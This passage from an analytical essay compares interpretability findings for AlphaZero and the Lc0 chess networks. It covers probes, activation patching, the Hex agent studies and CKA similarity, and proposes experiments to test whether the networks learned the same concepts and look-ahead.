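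Convolutions also complicate the test, because neighbouring squares may hold copies of the same information. Patching a single square could then have little effect even if the network relies on what is stored there. Repeating the test on three-by-three groups of squares would help. In the network's first few blocks, many patches cannot have any effect, because the difference between the two positions has not yet spread across the board.

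The patching result would replicate directly if the 3rd move's squares stood out in AlphaZero's middle blocks as they do in T82's. DeepMind should report puzzles with and without sacrifices separately, because the effect in T82 was much stronger in puzzles with sacrifices. If the squares did not stand out, DeepMind would also need to train a probe for the 3rd move. If the probe failed too, AlphaZero would probably not be computing that move in these puzzles, at least not in a form like T82's. If the probe succeeded, the network might hold the information without using it, or spread it over too many squares for the patches to remove.

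A smaller version of the experiment would test the original claim about mate threats. It would use positions in which the opponent threatens mate and only one move prevents it, each paired with a copy changed slightly to remove the threat. If AlphaZero uses information about the threat, patching in activations from the copy should make the defensive move less likely. McGrath and colleagues considered changing activations to see whether the network uses a concept, but worried that artificial values would produce incoherent results. Patching reduces that risk because the replacement values come from a real run of the network, although the mixture of two runs is still unusual. Outsiders could first try both versions on one of the old 20-block Lc0 networks, to check whether the method works on convolutional networks before anyone at DeepMind runs it.

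## How differences in network, training and data limit the comparison

The AlphaZero and Lc0 studies differ in the design and training of the networks, and in the positions and probes the researchers used. Any of these differences could make the networks look more or less alike than they are, but each one affects only some of the findings.

### Convolution and attention

A 3×3 convolution reaches only neighbouring squares, so AlphaZero needs several blocks to connect the two ends of a bishop's diagonal, but an attention head in T82, the Lc0 transformer from the look-ahead studies, can connect them in one layer. McGrath and colleagues note that a probe on AlphaZero's earliest layers can therefore detect a capture only if the capturing piece is close to its target.

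Information crosses the board in about four blocks, so AlphaZero's 20 blocks could carry it across five times. The limit affects where in the network a finding appears much more than whether it can appear at all. For instance, if a probe could detect threats at T82's layer 2 but not before AlphaZero's block 5, the two networks might still be computing the same thing.

AlphaZero has no attention heads, so findings about particular heads cannot carry over to it directly. It has no direct counterpart to L12H12, which connects the 3rd move's square with the 1st move's, or to the heads that follow the way a piece moves. Other transformers may not have close equivalents either, because T82 relies unusually heavily on its heads. Jenner and colleagues report that its MLPs, which process each square separately, have a hidden layer of only 1,024 numbers. A transformer of this width would normally have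 about 3,000.

AlphaZero could still perform the same function in another way. McGrath and colleagues found a few activations in its first layer that seem to respond to a way of moving rather than to one type of piece. One varies with whether a bishop or queen is on f3, and another with whether an opposing rook or queen is on e5. These activations are a natural place to start looking for a counterpart to T82's bishop and rook heads.

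T82's input also includes some chess geometry. According to Jenner and colleagues, each square comes with 64 ones and zeros that mark which other squares some type of piece could reach from there in one move. AlphaZero's input has nothing like this, so it had to learn what a diagonal is. The resemblance between T82's piece-movement heads and AlphaZero's factors for diagonal moves is therefore weaker evidence that both networks learned the same thing on their own.

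A network's design also limits which methods researchers can repeat on it. McGrath and colleagues could use non-negative matrix factorisation on AlphaZero because its blocks set negative numbers to zero. T82 instead re-centres and rescales each square's numbers as they pass through the network, so many of them should be negative, and the same factorisation would not work without changes.

### Self-play and learning from an earlier network

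AlphaZero learned from its own games. Jenner and colleagues report that T82 learned from the search results of an earlier Lc0 network, while Sandmann and colleagues say T82 was trained by AlphaZero's method, with games from self-play. Both accounts could be true if the earlier network played those games against itself and T82 then learned from them.

This difference casts most doubt on comparisons of when a network learns something. AlphaZero started with a million positions from random games, whereas T82 could learn from a strong search from its first step. Training settings can also change the timing between two self-play runs. McGrath and colleagues note that AlphaZero's sudden grasp of openings, after about 25,000 steps, would come earlier or later if the copies that play the training games were replaced at a different rate. An Lc0 network could therefore learn the same concepts on another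 schedule without contradicting the AlphaZero results.

Findings about the finished networks are safer to compare, since both policy heads learned to match the output of a search. The main exception is the preference for safe play that Sandmann and colleagues found in T82's late layers. They explain it as a habit that suits the games T82 learned from, and AlphaZero learned from different games. For example, in 80% of its training games, AlphaZero resigned once its expected score fell to 5% or less, and it played the other 20% to the end. Many positions just before mate therefore never occurred in its training. A program with a different rule for resigning could learn to treat mating attacks differently, even with an identical network architecture.

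### Past positions

Before Jenner and colleagues retrained T82 to ignore earlier positions, they tried three substitutes for the real game history: an empty history, the current position repeated, and an invented but legal sequence. In most cases the substitutes hardly changed the output, but in some they changed it a lot, for reasons the researchers could not identify. After the retraining, some attention heads they had already interpreted still seemed to serve the same function, though the researchers did not test this systematically.

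Since Sandmann and colleagues later found the same look-ahead patterns in the original T82, the change to the input is unlikely to explain them.

Move history could matter more for concepts about threats. Jenner and colleagues suggest that knowing the opponent's last move may make it easier to tell what the opponent is threatening. The probed AlphaZero network had that information, so a network without it might score lower on threats even if it was otherwise similar. Giving both networks the real history would solve this. That history exists for positions from the ChessBase archive and for Lichess puzzles, since both come from recorded games.

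### Human games and filtered puzzles

McGrath and colleagues drew positions from ordinary human games, while the look-ahead studies used puzzles that a weak network fails to solve. The choice of positions affects the scores because r² measures a probe's errors relative to how much the concept varies in those positions.

A difference in r² between AlphaZero and Lc0 means little unless both scores come from the same positions, because r² depends on how much the evaluation varies across the positions tested. Suppose a probe for the total evaluation has a mean squared error of 1. On positions where the evaluation has a variance of 4, its r² is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. With the same network and the same error, r² is 0.5 on more even positions with a variance of 2, and 0.9 on very one-sided positions with a variance of 10.

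The look-ahead probe's accuracy also depends on the puzzles. It predicts the square of the third move 92% of the time in positions with one clear line of play. In an ordinary position, the opponent may have several good replies, each with a different best answer, so no probe could be that accurate. A lower score for AlphaZero on ordinary positions would therefore not show that AlphaZero looks ahead less than T82.

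Neither set of positions is typical of the networks' training data. Lovering and colleagues point out that human games differ from the games a program plays when it trains only against itself, and the Lichess puzzles also come from human games.

### Linear and bilinear probes

The two probes can detect different things. The linear probe for AlphaZero adds up separate contributions from the squares, so the contribution from h4 is the same whatever the network stores for g6. The bilinear probe for T82 multiplies what the network stores for two squares, so the contribution from h4 depends on g6, and the probe can detect that the two squares belong to the same line of play. It also has the advantage of taking the first move's target square from T82's own output.

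The probes also treat the board differently. The linear probe has separate weights for every square, and its penalty pushes most of them to zero. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network that marks the opponent's queen on any square where it can be captured. A sparse probe might keep weights only for the squares where this happens most often and miss the other cases, even though the network marks those too. The bilinear probe applies the same 49,152 weights (two matrices of 32 × 768) to every square, so it avoids this problem.

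If a sparse linear probe failed to find the third move in AlphaZero, that would therefore not conflict with the result for T82. Training both kinds of probe on both networks would help show whether a difference in results came from the probe or the network.

### How much two AlphaZero runs differ

Two copies of AlphaZero would not match exactly if they started from different random weights, so Lc0 should not be expected to match AlphaZero more closely than those copies match each other. McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run and describe the development of concepts as remarkably consistent, but the moves were less consistent. The table shows the policy head's probabilities for Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5) at the end of four runs.

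| Training run | 3...Nf6 | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| B | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| C | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| D | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

The difference between two runs can be measured by how much probability must shift between moves to turn one row into the other. If all the remaining moves count as one group, this difference is 3.4 percentage points between A and D, 3.9 between B and C, and 81 to 87 for every other pair. An Lc0 network that preferred 3...a6 would therefore agree almost perfectly with two AlphaZero runs and hardly at all with the other two.

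A substitute for AlphaZero could therefore represent the same concepts and still play different moves. The published results do not quite prove this, because McGrath and colleagues number the two probed runs 3 and 1 but do not say which of the four runs in the opening comparison these are. If they were a random pair from the four, there would be a two in three chance that they preferred different replies.

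Separate training runs are also likely to disagree about the Ruy Lopez, because Black's two main replies are about equally good. They should agree much more often where only one move wins. A disagreement between Lc0 and AlphaZero over 3...Nf6 is therefore uninformative, but repeated disagreements over forced wins would suggest a real difference. Broader features of the opening play varied less between runs than the choice of reply did. In three runs, the spread of first moves was 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, or about seven or eight equally likely moves.

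For concepts, the second run could provide a numerical standard. One way to measure the distance between two networks A and B is

D(A, B) = average over layers of |s_A − s_B|

where s is the probe's score for one concept. If the two AlphaZero runs differed by 0.03 on average, an Lc0 network that differed from either by 0.04 would be about as similar as anyone could expect, and one that differed by 0.20 would not. These numbers are invented. McGrath and colleagues published the plots for both runs but no such distance, and a single pair of runs can't show how much the distance itself varies.

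### Evidence from Hex

The best published comparison of several AlphaZero-style networks concerns Hex, a game where two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board. Lovering and colleagues studied four agents that Jones had trained on a 9×9 board, with two, four, eight and eight layers. McGrath and colleagues cite an earlier workshop paper on Hex by Lovering's group.

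Lovering and colleagues probed for nine patterns that Hex players know, using about 2,500 artificial boards for each. One is the bridge, in which two pieces can always connect because blocking one of the two cells between them leaves the other free. They called a pattern short-term if completing it would win the game immediately, and long-term if the player would still need more moves to win. In the main agent, which has eight layers, probes detected long-term patterns best in the middle layers and short-term ones best in the last layers. The researchers report the same tendency in the two-layer and four-layer agents.

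The first layer of these Hex agents combines all the cells at once, and no layer uses small convolutions or attention, so the network has to learn which cells are neighbours. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the main agent's first-layer weights matched the real neighbours almost perfectly. If concepts were ordered similarly by depth in Hex and chess, it would therefore be hard to attribute the similarity to convolution.

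Lovering and colleagues think AlphaZero's chess results show a similar ordering, since probes detect check best in later layers and material imbalance best in earlier ones. They call their sorting of the chess concepts informal, and it relies on reading the published plots. T82's results are loosely similar, with the 3rd move's square mattering most in the middle layers and the 1st move's in the last. But all these networks have to produce a move at the end, so information about the immediate move would probably be strongest there in almost any design. Lovering and colleagues also suggest this explanation, and add that short-term patterns may need information from more of the board.

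Hex also shows why the difference in training matters. Lovering and colleagues built boards on which an agent would win only if it used a given pattern correctly. During training, the search began to pass these tests before the policy head did, and test results improved before probe accuracy did. They infer that the search discovers a pattern first and the network then learns it. T82 could not have learned in quite this order, because it imitated search results from a network that had already done much of this learning.

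The boards had to be forced because moves alone don't reliably show what an agent knows. AlphaZero's training gives no extra reward for winning quickly. In one position where the agent had already secured the win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. A chess network that passes over a known winning idea may likewise have found another winning move.

The Hex study is good evidence that a broad pattern in the probing results can hold across networks of different sizes. It is weaker evidence about Lc0 and AlphaZero, since all four agents came from the same training program and the researchers did not compare the agents' activations directly.

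### Measuring similarity directly

A direct comparison must cope with the fact that two networks store different numbers of activations in an arbitrary order. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposes centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the networks group their inputs. A researcher runs both networks on the same positions and subtracts each activation's average. For every pair of positions i and j, the researcher then calculates K_ij = x_i · x_j from the first network's activations and L_ij = y_i · y_j from the second's. The similarity is

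CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

CKA ranges from 0 to 1. For example, suppose two networks have a single activation each, and we compare them on three positions. If the first network gives the values 1, 0 and −1 and the second gives 2, 0 and −2, the CKA is 1, because both arrange the positions in the same way. If the second network gives 1, −2 and 1 instead, the CKA is 0.

The 2019 paper reports that CKA consistently matched corresponding layers of networks that had different random starts or different designs, where other measures failed. The networks it tested include image-recognition networks, so it is unclear how well CKA would work for chess. Those image networks shared mainly the directions along which their activations varied most. In chess, such directions might reflect material or the stage of the game. Two networks could then have a high CKA but differ in how they handle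 a rare sacrifice.

Nobody appears to have published a CKA comparison of two chess networks, although anyone could make one for Lc0. Poupart's comparison of features in two Lc0 checkpoints comes closest. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all ran their interventions on T82, so they do not compare networks.

DeepMind could compare AlphaZero with Lc0 without releasing anything sensitive by running both networks on a public set of positions and publishing one similarity score (CKA) for each pair of layers. Repeating the calculation between its repeat training runs would show how high a CKA to expect from networks that differ only in their random initialization.

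### An experiment to connect the two bodies of evidence

Outsiders could learn a good deal by running both concept probes and patching on both designs of Lc0 network. Hammersborg and Strümke have already probed the convolutional T30 networks for eight concepts, and there are patching results for T82. The remaining tests are patching on a T30 network and concept probes on T82.

To compare the networks by probing, a researcher would give both the same human games with their real histories and train the same sparse probes for Stockfish 8's terms and the simpler concepts. Since T30 has 20 blocks and T82 has 15 layers, the researcher should compare scores at the same fraction of each network's depth. The researcher would also need to run the probes on an untrained network of each design as a control, because concepts may be easier or harder to probe in an untrained transformer than in an untrained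 convolutional network.

For the patching half of the test, the researcher would use puzzles that both networks solve, along with altered positions in which the right move no longer works for either. The researcher would need to apply the same extra patches to T30 as to AlphaZero, on groups of neighbouring squares and on the squares where the moves start. The final part of the test would be a bilinear probe for the third move.

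| Concept scores | 3rd move's squares stand out | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | In both networks | The design matters little for these findings, and look-ahead in AlphaZero becomes more likely |
| Similar | Only in the transformer | Transformers can stand in for AlphaZero on concepts, but not on look-ahead |
| Different | In both networks | Look-ahead does not require attention, but concept scores depend on the network |
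| Different | Only in the transformer | Only convolutional Lc0 networks are reasonable substitutes for AlphaZero |

The two rows in which only the transformer shows an effect may not reflect a real difference between the networks, because patching can miss information that a convolutional network has copied to many squares. They would be convincing evidence of a difference only if the bilinear probe also did little better on T30 than on an untrained copy of T30.

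The effect could also disappear in T82 when the puzzles are limited to those both networks solve. That would suggest that the earlier result depends on the hardest puzzles, and the experiment would provide little evidence about the two designs. An effect in T30 alone would be so unexpected that the researcher should first check the code.

T30 and T82 differ in design, training and strength, so a gap between their results could come from any of the three. T78 and BT1 would be a useful second pair, since T78 is convolutional, BT1 is a transformer, and they were about equally strong. Training two small networks of each design on Lc0's public training data would be a cleaner test. Differences between networks of the same design would show how much results vary by chance, and only a larger gap between designs would count as an effect of design.

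The choice of convolutional network also matters because some have squeeze-and-excitation layers, which average over the whole board and can pass a piece count to every square at once. These averages don't show where a piece stands, so the network would still need several blocks to trace a bishop's diagonal. A network with these layers would be a good substitute for AlphaZero in tests of piece movement, but a poorer one in tests of concepts such as material.
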